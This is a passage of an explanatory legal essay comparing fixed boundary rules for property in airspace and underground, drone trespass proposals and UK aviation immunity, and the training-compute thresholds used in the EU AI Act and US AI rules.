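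Massachusetts kept a fixed height as the boundary. In *Mary C. Burnham & others vs. Beverly Airways, Inc., & others* (1942), aircraft from a private airport flew over a house and its gardens below the minimum height set by the state's aeronautical commission. The court found that the flights were not a nuisance because they would not affect the health or comfort of a normal person. It still held that they were trespasses and that an injunction should stop them, except in emergencies. The court asked whether the pilots flew below the minimum height, whereas the Ninth Circuit in *Hinman* had asked whether the flights did any harm.

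### A safety rule becomes a property line

The 500-foot figure goes back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Congress opened the "navigable airspace" to the public and defined it as the air above the minimum safe altitudes of flight, the lowest heights at which aircraft were allowed to fly except during take-off and landing. Congress let the Secretary of Commerce set these altitudes, and he chose 1,000 feet over the congested parts of towns and 500 feet elsewhere. Over a town, pilots also had to stay high enough to make a reasonably safe emergency landing, even if that meant flying above 1,000 feet.

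The rules were meant to give a pilot whose engine failed over a town enough height to glide to open ground, and the Secretary had to estimate how much height that took. But Congress had defined the public's airspace by the minimum he set, so he was also deciding where the public's right to fly over private land began.

The minimum heights had become more complicated by 1946, when the US Supreme Court listed them in *Causby*. Airlines had to stay above 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet by night. For other aircraft the minimum ranged from 300 to 1,000 feet, depending on the type of aircraft and the terrain. These differences make sense as safety rules, since a pilot in the dark needs more room for error, but they are an odd way to define property. A farmer does not use more of the air above his land at night, and the air 400 feet above his barn could be navigable for a light aircraft but not for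 an airliner.

The regulator had approved the 83-foot glide path over the Causbys' farm, but that height was not one of these minimums. Justice Douglas reasoned that a glide path governs how a pilot lands, while a minimum safe altitude marks the bottom of the navigable airspace, and Congress had defined that airspace only by minimum safe altitudes. He added that if the definition covered all the air needed for landing, the government could fly low enough to make a house uninhabitable and owe nothing, which even its lawyers did not claim.

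Justice Black thought this distinction unworkable. Landing and taking off are the most dangerous parts of a flight, and he could not believe that Congress had told the regulator to set safe heights for cruising and ignore the rest. He was right that the regulator had to control landings, but Douglas had not denied it. A regulator can tell a pilot how steeply to descend without giving him a right to the air he descends through, and the Massachusetts court had said much the same in 1930. In 1958 Congress adopted Black's view of the definition by adding the airspace needed for take-off and landing.

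Judges continued to use 500 feet after *Causby*, but mostly as a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion a court draws from a fact unless the affected party disproves it. *Drones, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities*, the 2022 version of Skorup's paper, cites a long line of cases in which landowners claimed compensation from the government. Courts found a taking almost automatically when flights were below 500 feet, even if the flights were brief. Above 500 feet, they presumed there was no taking, but an owner could still win by proving that the flights had destroyed or substantially impaired the property.

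The American Law Institute's commentary on section 159 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives looser figures. A flight at 500 feet or more is ordinarily outside the immediate reaches. A flight within 50 feet of the ground that interferes with actual use is clearly inside them, and one within 150 feet that interferes may present a question of fact. The commentary gives no guidance for flights between 150 and 500 feet.

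That gap mattered little while only crop-sprayers and aircraft near runways flew so low. It became important with drones, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the present regulator, generally requires small drones to stay below 400 feet, which is lower than the height that had settled most disputes about aeroplanes. The FAA has also never set a minimum height for drones. Officials at its parent department, the Department of Transportation, told GAO that for a drone the navigable airspace begins at "zero feet", or the blades of grass.

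A minimum safe altitude of zero may be reasonable for a small drone, since a machine weighing a few pounds does not need 500 feet to recover from an engine failure. But if the landowner's control also ends where navigable airspace begins, a homeowner would have no control even over the air at the height of a clothesline. *Causby* might still protect an owner whose land became unusable, but it is much less clear that it would help someone who only wanted a drone to leave.

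### The 200-foot line for drones

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt, did try to choose a height with landowners in mind. In late 2017 it began work on a law of trespass by drone. The drafting committee's first four versions drew a line at either 100 or 200 feet above the ground and any structures on it. An operator who flew below the line without the landowner's consent would generally be trespassing, even if the drone bothered no one. *The Drone Revolution Shakes Up Tort Law*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes exceptions for emergencies and flights under a court order.

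The committee wanted to answer the question *Causby* had left open. It thought requiring substantial interference had made sense when aircraft rarely came near people's homes, but not when there were millions of drones. It also hoped owners would gain some privacy as a side effect.

Jason Snead of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported the line because it balanced a young industry's interests against owners' traditional right to keep intruders out. He warned that back gardens could otherwise become public highways. Snead wrote that an industry representative, when asked what height would be acceptable, reportedly answered "zero". Reginald Govan, a former chief counsel of the FAA, defended the states' power to protect privacy through trespass law. Others liked the idea of a line but wanted a different height. One lawyer told GAO that about 150 feet would be a better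 compromise, and an academic suggested somewhere below the treetops.

Drone companies and their trade associations opposed the rule. They argued that only the federal government could create no-fly zones, that the rule would stifle a new industry, and that the committee had misread *Causby*, which they said depended on harm to the land and not on entry into the air above it. One industry representative doubted that anyone looking up could tell a drone at 100 feet from one at 200.

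The chief lawyers of the Department of Transportation and the FAA then wrote to reject the committee's suggestion that the FAA had agreed to a 200-foot exclusion zone. They said such a rule would be "in tension with decades of established precedent", though the FAA took no official position on the draft. The committee's chair offered two compromises, but neither satisfied the critics. One would have presumed that flights below the line were trespasses but let operators prove otherwise, and the other would have let each state pick its own height.

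In early 2019 the committee dropped the fixed height boundary. Its new draft made an operator liable for intentionally flying over someone's land and substantially interfering with its use. To decide whether the interference was substantial, a court would weigh 12 factors, including the altitude, duration and purpose of the flights, whether people on the ground saw or heard the drone, and whether it harassed livestock. The court would also weigh anything else it thought relevant. The drone companies called this a "thoughtful, reasoned set of compromises".

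Property lawyers then objected. A section of the American Bar Association called the test unworkable, and a board that advises on model property laws asked the commission to restore the height line, at least as a presumption. Harvard professor Henry Smith pointed out that flying a drone one inch above a lawn would no longer be an ordinary trespass. One of the committee's members worried that owners would have to sue over every nuisance flight, because a court might otherwise treat their silence as consent. The commission withdrew the draft in July 2019 and suspended the project in January 2020.

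The industry's point about judging height by eye was fair, but it also applied to the replacement, which included altitude among its 12 factors. The industry's legal argument was also less decisive than it sounded, because any trespass rule makes some flights unlawful. A height limit and a harm test therefore differ partly in degree.

The companies had a more practical reason to prefer the factors. Google's delivery drones in Virginia were cruising at between 100 and 200 feet. Under a 200-foot line, these flights would have been trespasses wherever the landowner had not agreed to them. The company could expect to win most of its cases under the 12 factors, and few homeowners would sue over a delivery drone passing overhead.

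### Choosing the number

Some states and towns have set their own height limits. Nevada lets an owner who has given the operator notice object to flights below 250 feet, while Oregon's equivalent limit is 400 feet. Silverthorne, Colorado, generally prohibits flying drones less than 40 feet above rooftops. Scholars who want a national line have suggested 200, 350 and 500 feet.

Skorup wants courts to presume that regular drone flights below 200 feet are trespasses, unless Congress or the FAA acts first. He points out that the FAA generally does not require builders near airports to notify it of structures under 200 feet tall, a sign that the federal government has little interest in the air below that height. He also argues that most small drones are fairly quiet above 200 feet, though he admits that more evidence on noise is needed. He cites the Virginia deliveries, where local mayors had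 heard no major complaints, but those drones were flying below 200 feet, which suggests that the line could be lower.

Skorup wrote the paper at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and sat on a Texas advisory committee on urban air mobility. He wants states to lease the air above public roads to drone companies. Those leases would be worth much more if the companies could not take a short cut over people's gardens, so a strong right for landowners helps his leasing proposal. This is a reason to look for noise measurements from somebody else, though it does not make his argument wrong.

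In *Who Owns the Sky?*, a 2026 article in a student law journal, Yin argues that Congress should set the boundary by statute, with state trespass law applying below it and federal authority above. This would settle which government has authority, and Congress has far more power to impose an answer than the Uniform Law Commission had. But Yin does not name a height. The article also relies in part on lawyers at Wiley Rein, a firm with a drone practice, who had criticized the commission's line for breaking up the airspace. Their objection would apply equally to a federal line at 200 feet. It is fairly easy to get agreement that there should be a fixed height, but the commission's experience suggests that the agreement ends once someone proposes a specific one.

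### Three hundred metres down

English judges never developed an ordinary-use test for what lies underground. In *Bocardo*, an oil company had drilled three wells diagonally from neighbouring land, passing about 800 to 2,800 feet beneath a Surrey estate. The wells did not disturb the surface, and the estate could not have sold the oil because petroleum in the ground belongs to the Crown. The UK Supreme Court still held that the company had trespassed. Lord Hope thought heat and pressure must make ownership absurd at some depth, but these wells were nowhere near it. He did not think the aircraft cases were a useful guide to ownership below ground.

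The trial judge had awarded the owner 9 per cent of the income from the oil, or more than £600,000, but the Supreme Court, by three votes to two, allowed only £1,000. Even such a small trespass claim could delay a project, because the company needed either the owner's agreement or a court order. This was a serious problem for fracking, which extracts gas or oil by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, because the wells run sideways for long distances under many people's land.

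Parliament responded with the Infrastructure Act 2015, which gives companies in England and Wales a right to use land at least 300 metres below the surface to extract petroleum or deep geothermal energy. Landowners still own the rock, but they can no longer refuse access at that depth. A company drilling the *Bocardo* wells today would still need permission for the shallowest stretches, which are 800 feet (about 244 metres) down.

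The same Act separately forbids fracking less than 1,000 metres down, which keeps the cracks well away from drinking water. A company can have the right to run a well under someone's house at 400 metres but not to fracture the rock there. Because the Act sets the two depths separately, owners' rights don't have to be inferred from a rule about water pollution. The property rule has had little testing, as the government halted fracking in England in 2019. Most respondents to the government's consultation had opposed the change.

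### Room around the line

The exact height that aviation officials chose hardly mattered for cruising aircraft. An airliner flies at more than 30,000 feet and a farmhouse is perhaps 30 feet tall, so 400 or 800 feet would have kept them apart about as well as 500. The 300-metre depth could also have been somewhat different, because cellars, foundations and most water wells stop far above it. But near a runway, and in the few hundred feet where drones fly, landowners and operators want to use the same air, so any line would mean a large loss for one or the other. A line at 200 feet would have taken from drone operators half of the 400 feet they are allowed to use, and a line at 100 feet would have taken from landowners the space just above their trees.

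People also accepted a number more easily when being on the wrong side of it had minor consequences. Hahn's 500-foot limit threatened to close an airport. When later courts used the same figure to decide whether the government owed money, the aircraft kept flying, and a landowner could still try to prove serious harm from flights above the limit. In the case of underground land, the courts had already valued the owner's loss at £1,000 before Parliament took away the owner's power to refuse access.

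The borrowed figures had another weakness, which appeared decades later with small drones. For aeroplanes, 500 feet happened to be both a safe height and high enough to meet landowners' needs, even though the first depends on the aircraft and the second on the land. The regulator saw no need for a minimum height for small drones, but homeowners still needed the space just above their gardens.

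## The statutory right to fly over private land

The ordinary-use test and the fixed heights both limit how much air a landowner owns. A legislature can instead leave ownership alone and take away the owner's right to sue over a flight. A British Act of 1920 stopped people suing for trespass because of a flight alone, provided that the aircraft was at a reasonable height and its pilot had obeyed the aviation rules. People often confuse the two approaches. In 1928, for example, a peer told the House of Lords that the Act had clearly laid down that flying over someone's land was "no trespass" (Hansard, 1928).

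The difference matters when a pilot breaks those rules. Suppose he flies over a farm at 3,000 feet in an aircraft he failed to register. If the farmer's property ends a few hundred feet up, the pilot never entered it, and his offence is a matter for the regulator. If the farmer owns all the air above his land and the law only bars him from suing pilots who obey the rules, he can sue this pilot. The burden of proof also changes, because a landowner has to prove that an aircraft entered his property, while a pilot who relies on an immunity has to prove that he met its conditions.

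### The Uniform Aeronautics Act

The body now called the Uniform Law Commission approved a model statute, the Uniform Aeronautics Act, in 1922. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's version, *Aeronautics*, became law in February 1923. It gives landowners the space above their land, with no upper limit, but "subject to the right of flight". Flying over the land is lawful unless the pilot flies so low as to interfere with the "then existing use" of the land or the space over it, or flies in a way that puts people or property below in imminent danger. Landing without consent is unlawful except in an emergency, and even then someone has to pay for any damage.

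The words "then existing" settle the conflict between *Hinman* and *Causby* in favour of current use, so a farmer cannot object to a flight because of a silo he has not built. But he still owns the air and can build the silo when he likes, and after that, pilots must keep clear of it.

The Act also makes the owner of an aircraft "absolutely liable" for injuries that the aircraft, or anything falling from it, causes on the ground. Under this strict liability, a farmer with a wrecked barn does not have to prove that anyone was careless, although he loses the claim if his own negligence contributed to the damage. If the owner has leased the aircraft to someone else, the farmer can sue either or both of them. A pilot who neither owns nor leases the aircraft is liable only for his own negligence. The farmer also gets a lien on the aircraft as security for the debt, which would be useful against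 an owner with nothing else worth seizing.

According to GAO, 23 states enacted the model law. The commissioners stopped recommending it in 1943 because they thought it was no longer useful as a uniform law, but their decision did not repeal the state laws. In 2017, a legal commentator counted 22 states that still had the ownership clause.

Some of the commissioners had opposed the Act because they thought it took property from landowners without paying for it. Government lawyers had shared this worry. One suggested that Congress use eminent domain to buy the air above all the private land in the country. Another proposed a constitutional amendment, which would take longer but cost less. The Act's wording avoided the need for either. It *declared* that landowners owned the air subject to a right of flight, as if the public had always had that right. On that view, the landowners had lost nothing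 and were owed no compensation.

This was convenient, and the opponents had reason to be suspicious of it. But *Johnson v. Curtiss* was not decided until 1923, so in 1922 the commissioners could fairly say that no court had yet given landowners the right they were supposedly losing.

### The British exchange

Britain had already legislated. In August 1920 Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for Air, presented a bill to the House of Commons that largely followed the advice of a wartime committee on air transport. He explained that it would abolish "actions for mere aerial trespass" and instead impose absolute liability to compensate people injured on the ground (Hansard, 1920). One member called out "No royalty in the air!", presumably thinking of the payments that landowners collected on coal.

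The provision became section 9 of the Air Navigation Act 1920. Parliament re-enacted it as section 40 of the Civil Aviation Act 1949 and again, in nearly the same words, as section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, which is still in force. New South Wales's *Damage by Aircraft Act, 1952* copies the immunity almost word for word and also follows it with a rule on damage.

Under section 76(1), nobody can sue for trespass or nuisance "by reason only of" an aircraft's flight over property, or the ordinary incidents of that flight, if the aircraft flies at a reasonable height and its operator has complied with any Air Navigation Order, the main form of British aviation rules. Whether a height is reasonable depends on the wind, the weather and all the other circumstances. The section gives no figure in feet, so a height that would be unreasonable on a clear afternoon might be reasonable under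 low cloud.

The second subsection makes the aircraft's owner pay for material loss or damage to people or property on the ground, without proof of negligence. If someone else was legally to blame, the owner can recover the money from them. Someone who hires an aircraft for more than 14 days and supplies the crew takes the owner's place.

This looks like a bargain in which landowners gave up their claims over harmless flights and the aviation industry agreed to pay for accidents. In December 1999, a Korean Airlines Boeing 747 crashed in Hatfield Forest about two minutes after taking off from Stansted, and people living nearby claimed for psychiatric injury. In *Leonard James Glen & Others v Korean Airlines Company Limited* (2003), the airline argued in the High Court that Parliament had made such a trade-off in 1920, that a trade-off is like a contract, and that the court should therefore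 give "material loss or damage" its 1920 meaning, which the airline said was physical damage only.

Mr Justice Simon disagreed. He read the ministers' speeches and found only an intention to reconcile conflicting interests, which is common in legislation. He also thought the two subsections dealt with separate matters, and he held that loss or damage could include psychiatric injury.

He was right that it was a poor sort of contract, because the benefits went to people other than those who gave something up. A walker hit by a falling wheel can claim under section 76, although he owns no land and never had a right to sue over aircraft, while a family near a runway may have lost a valuable claim over noise. The airline in *Glen* relied on a 1981 Scottish case about damage to Gogar Castle. In that case, Lord Jauncey thought Parliament had abolished claims for disturbance and inconvenience but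 had given people with material damage a remedy at least as good as the old one. He refused to confine that remedy to single incidents, so it could cover a building that many flights had gradually damaged. If civil airliners had flown over the Causbys' farm under this rule, at a height the court thought reasonable, the family could perhaps have recovered the value of the dead chickens, but nothing for the lost sleep.

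The strict liability applies at every height, whether or not the flight was lawful. Parliament therefore did not need to set a height limit to make aircraft owners pay for crashes. Some people who propose liability rules for AI also like that such rules can work without a threshold.

### A right of transit that somebody pays for

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 declared a public right of air navigation through the navigable airspace. At first the right covered only interstate and foreign flights, but in 1938 Congress extended it to flights within a single state. After a series of fatal collisions between civil and military aircraft, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which also extended the right to the airspace that aircraft need for takeoff and landing.

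In *Braniff Airways v. Nebraska Board of Equalization and Assessment* (1954), the US Supreme Court treated the aviation statutes as an exercise of Congress's power to regulate commerce, not as a claim to own the air. Unlike Parliament, Congress did not pair the right to fly with strict liability for damage on the ground, and left liability for that damage to the states.

In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Supreme Court held that low flights could still amount to a taking, although the 1958 amendment had seemed to supersede *Causby* by putting glide paths inside the navigable airspace. Aircraft using a county airport in Pennsylvania had passed as low as 30 feet above houses. Justice Douglas, again writing for the majority, reasoned that an owner cannot use land without using some of the air above it, and that flights this low took away that use. The flights were lawful under the federal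 right of transit, but the owner was still entitled to compensation.

Deciding who had to pay was harder. The county pointed out that the airlines had flown the aircraft and that a federal agency had approved its runway plans. The landowners had first sued the airlines for trespass, but later dropped them from the case, apparently for tactical reasons. Douglas made the county pay. He reasoned that a county building an airport has to buy enough of the air at the end of the runway as well as the ground for the runway itself, and that here "by constitutional standards it did not acquire enough".

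Justice Black dissented again, this time with Justice Frankfurter. He now accepted that *Causby* bound him and that the landowners had lost property. But he argued that Congress had already appropriated the air for public use, so the United States should pay for it and the county had no duty to acquire it again. His argument has some force, since Congress wanted a national system of air travel and the county was paying for its part. Still, Douglas's answer requires payment from the body that chooses where to build, which gives it a reason to choose somewhere with fewer houses.

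Airports now commonly buy "avigation easements", rights to fly low over particular properties. The FAA's directives treat these easements as interests in land, so an airport with a federal grant must pay for them. Department of Transportation officials nevertheless declined to tell GAO whether they agreed with *Griggs*.

Owners can also be entitled to payment for airspace that nobody has built in. In 2006 the Nevada Supreme Court held that a county had taken a landowner's airspace by forbidding buildings more than 150 feet high near an airport. Congress can let aircraft fly over private land, but the Fifth Amendment sometimes requires compensation for the owner. Parliament has no such constraint, and in 1920 it removed landowners' claims without compensation.

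### What is left for the immunity to do

*Bernstein*, decided 57 years after Parliament created the section 76 immunity, seems to make that immunity redundant. If a landowner owns only the air he needs for the ordinary use of his land, a flight that doesn't affect that use is outside his property, so he has no claim for trespass and the pilot needs no defence. If the flight does affect that use, its height might seem unreasonable, in which case the defence would fail.

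Phippard thinks Parliament had in mind a band of unused air, which he calls a buffer zone. Such a zone would solve this problem, because a pilot flying through it would be trespassing without section 76's protection.

Part of the explanation is that in 1920 no English court had yet limited how far up a landowner's rights extended, and Parliament wanted to make sure that the ad coelum maxim could not stop aviation. It could do this without deciding whether the maxim was good law. *McNair's Law of the Air*, a leading textbook, described the section as removing liability for "technical legal injury (if any)", and the words in brackets suggest doubt about whether there had ever been a trespass to excuse. When Griffiths later limited ownership at common law in *Bernstein*, the immunity lost much of its purpose as a defence to trespass. The Estates Gazette reported that he considered it only as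 a further defence for an aircraft he had already found not to be trespassing.

The immunity also covers nuisance, which does not depend on who owns the air. In 2017 the Court of Appeal applied it to helicopters manoeuvring at an aerodrome near a neighbour's property. The helicopters had been on or above the aerodrome's own land, so trespass was not at issue. The trial judge had restricted the manoeuvres with an injunction. He thought that "flight" in section 76 meant travelling from one place to another, and that the flight itself had to be reasonable. The Court of Appeal held that he was wrong on both points and lifted the injunction, according to the New Law Journal's *Air traffic* (2017).

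Even in trespass, the puzzle arises only if a height that interferes with the use of the land below can't be reasonable. The ordinary-use test is about the owner's needs, but section 76 requires a court to consider the wind, the weather and everything else the pilot had to deal with. An air ambulance that flies in under low cloud and wrecks the decorations at a garden wedding has interfered with the use of the garden, but its height may still have been reasonable. The couple could then claim for the decorations under the second subsection, while the first would prevent a claim for the interrupted ceremony. That fits Lord Jauncey's view that Parliament had removed claims for real disturbance as well as for technical trespasses. So the immunity is needed in fewer cases than it was in 1920, but it has a purpose even without the buffer zone.

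A buffer zone would matter a great deal in court, however, because of the burden of proof. In *MBR Acres* the company lacked evidence of the drones' height. If it had owned a generous band of air, it would only have had to show that drones had entered it, and a pilot would then have had to prove that his height was reasonable and that he had obeyed the rules. The judgment does not mention section 76, as Phippard points out, and the judge did not consider whether the flights complied with the drone regulations.

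### The Law Commission on drones

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, has looked at section 76 as part of a three-year review of aviation law. In its consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024), the Commission took the view that the immunity applies to drones, but it found both conditions awkward.

For an ordinary aircraft, a "reasonable height" is partly a matter of keeping away from the ground, since most have to stay at least 150 to 600 metres up. Drones in the least regulated category usually have to stay below 120 metres, partly to separate them from other aircraft and partly because a drone that falls from higher up hits the ground harder. A court would therefore have to interpret the phrase differently for drones. Height may not be the main complaint, either. Drones are generally quieter than other aircraft, but some evidence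 suggests that people find their noise more annoying. Delivery companies may fly them over the same houses far more often than aircraft fly there now, and most will carry cameras.

The condition about obeying the rules has become less effective because it refers to Air Navigation Orders, while almost all the rules that govern drones are in regulations that Britain inherited from the European Union. As section 76 is worded, an operator could lose the immunity by failing to register an aircraft, which doesn't affect the people below, but keep it while flying a drone closer to people than the rules allow.

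In 2024 the Law Commission proposed making the immunity depend on compliance with the rules that limit intrusion, wherever those rules appear. *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of its final report published on 20 May 2026, keeps this approach. Recommendation 30 would give drone operators the immunity only if they had complied with aviation legislation "relevant to preventing intrusion into a claimant's land". The Commission did not want to add limits on noise or frequency to section 76 itself. It expects regulators to deal eventually with altitude, data capture and the number of flights, and it thinks regulation controls intrusion better than a longer list of conditions in a defence would.

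This would make the immunity depend again on how flights affect the people below, but only as far as the regulations protect them. One of the Law Commission's examples of a relevant rule is the maximum height. An operator who let a drone drift up to 130 metres would lose the immunity, although the people below would probably notice it less than a drone that stayed within the rule at 30 metres. Until there are rules about low and frequent flights over houses, operators could meet the new condition and still be a great nuisance. The Commission also did not recommend a height at which the landowner's airspace ends.

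The Commission was more content with the strict liability. Someone injured by a falling drone needs compensation as much as someone injured by a falling aeroplane, and a rule that makes the owner pay works the same way without a pilot on board. The only difficulty the Commission had raised in 2024 was about leases. Under section 76, liability passes to the customer when a lease lasts more than 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew. A drone may have no crew, so any lease of more than 14 days could make the customer liable, even if the owner had agreed to keep operating the drone. The Commission provisionally proposed that liability should pass only if the lease makes the customer responsible for operating the drone.

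Ministers have a year from publication to give a full response to the recommendations.

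## Compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws with a training-compute threshold all require someone to count the operations used in training, but they differ in what happens when a developer passes the threshold. In some, the threshold is a hard trigger, meaning that the law applies regardless of what the developer can show about the model. In the European Union, passing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, so the law applies unless the developer can show that its model is an exception. Other laws make the threshold one of several conditions that must all be met, so a developer that passes it may still fall outside the law because, for example, its revenue is too low.

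### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each training token. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, released three months later, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

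6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model is below it, and the larger one used nearly four times that much compute. Both are below 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American threshold.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over the threshold.

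A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, whose rated speed is 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so it would need about 53,000 weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they manage 40 per cent of the rated speed, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 13 weeks. A developer that used the rated speed instead would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

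There is more disagreement about which operations to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of general text, then improve it by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again each time someone adjusted it. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble.

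The EU's choice has aged better because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. A count without it would miss a large part of what makes some recent models capable. But including it makes the total harder to calculate, because the formula covers only pre-training.

Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method was critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of 2.5 equals about eight months of growth. An error of that size hardly matters to a legislator choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but it matters a good deal to a company whose model is near the threshold.

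### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the company that puts the model on the European market under its own name. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from attack.

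The Act defines systemic risk by capability rather than compute. A model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Recital 111 explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission therefore does not have to prove how capable each large model is, and a provider must argue that its own model is an exception.

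A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With that notice, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk and the duties apply from the day it passed the threshold, so a provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer is taking a risk.

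A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows before it starts that it will pass the threshold, and the two weeks begin then. Even if it has a good case, it may have to use forecasts to argue that the model will be unremarkable, because the model does not exist yet.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high impact capabilities. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the Act's criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. From six months after the designation, the provider can ask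 the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.

The law can correct errors in both directions because a provider can rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The chair of the American drone committee had offered a similar presumption as a compromise over the 200-foot line. The EU's version still depends on officials having the staff and evidence to judge individual models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal Commission note, lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work the Commission moved down its agenda for the year.

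The same note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the statute, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. By the following April the Commission had still not committed itself, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

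The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the compute threshold unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

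The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A lower line, and a fraction

Before asking whether a model has systemic risk, a company needs to know whether it is a general-purpose model. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of different tasks. This definition is a standard, and the Commission worried that many small companies would struggle to apply it. The Commission also thought it was not feasible to list every ability such a model must have.

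The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The figure comes from a recital in the AI Act suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. A billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which indicates what the Commission means by "large". The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it after finding that the models below 10²³ FLOP among its examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

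The worked examples in the guidelines show how little the number settles by itself. All but one of the models the Commission places outside the definition took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the indicator:

- A model that plays chess and a model that forecasts the weather are outside because they produce neither language nor pictures.
- A model that transcribes speech meets the indicator but is still outside, since transcribing speech is all it does well.
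- A model that makes sound effects can produce speech too, but loses the thread within a short conversation, and is also outside.

A model below 10²³ can also come under the Act if it is unusually general. The indicator is therefore weaker than the presumption at 10²⁵, and it does not bind the courts. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

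Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3 70B, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thousands of businesses fine-tune existing models, for instance to answer questions about their own products, and it would make little sense to treat each of them as the maker of a new general-purpose model.

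Many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train a model, so a modifier may have no way of knowing the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modifier can then use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other models, the fallback is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

On Heim and Koessler's figures, even the heaviest ordinary fine-tuning used less than half the compute that the one-third test requires. The Commission intended this and says that most modifications will not meet the test. Modifications that meet it bring lighter duties, because the modifier has to document only its own changes and the new data.

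### The American 10²⁶

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about it, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Crossing a threshold triggered these duties automatically, but they only required companies to supply information. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

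California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties. The bill covered models whose training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have been responsible for a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

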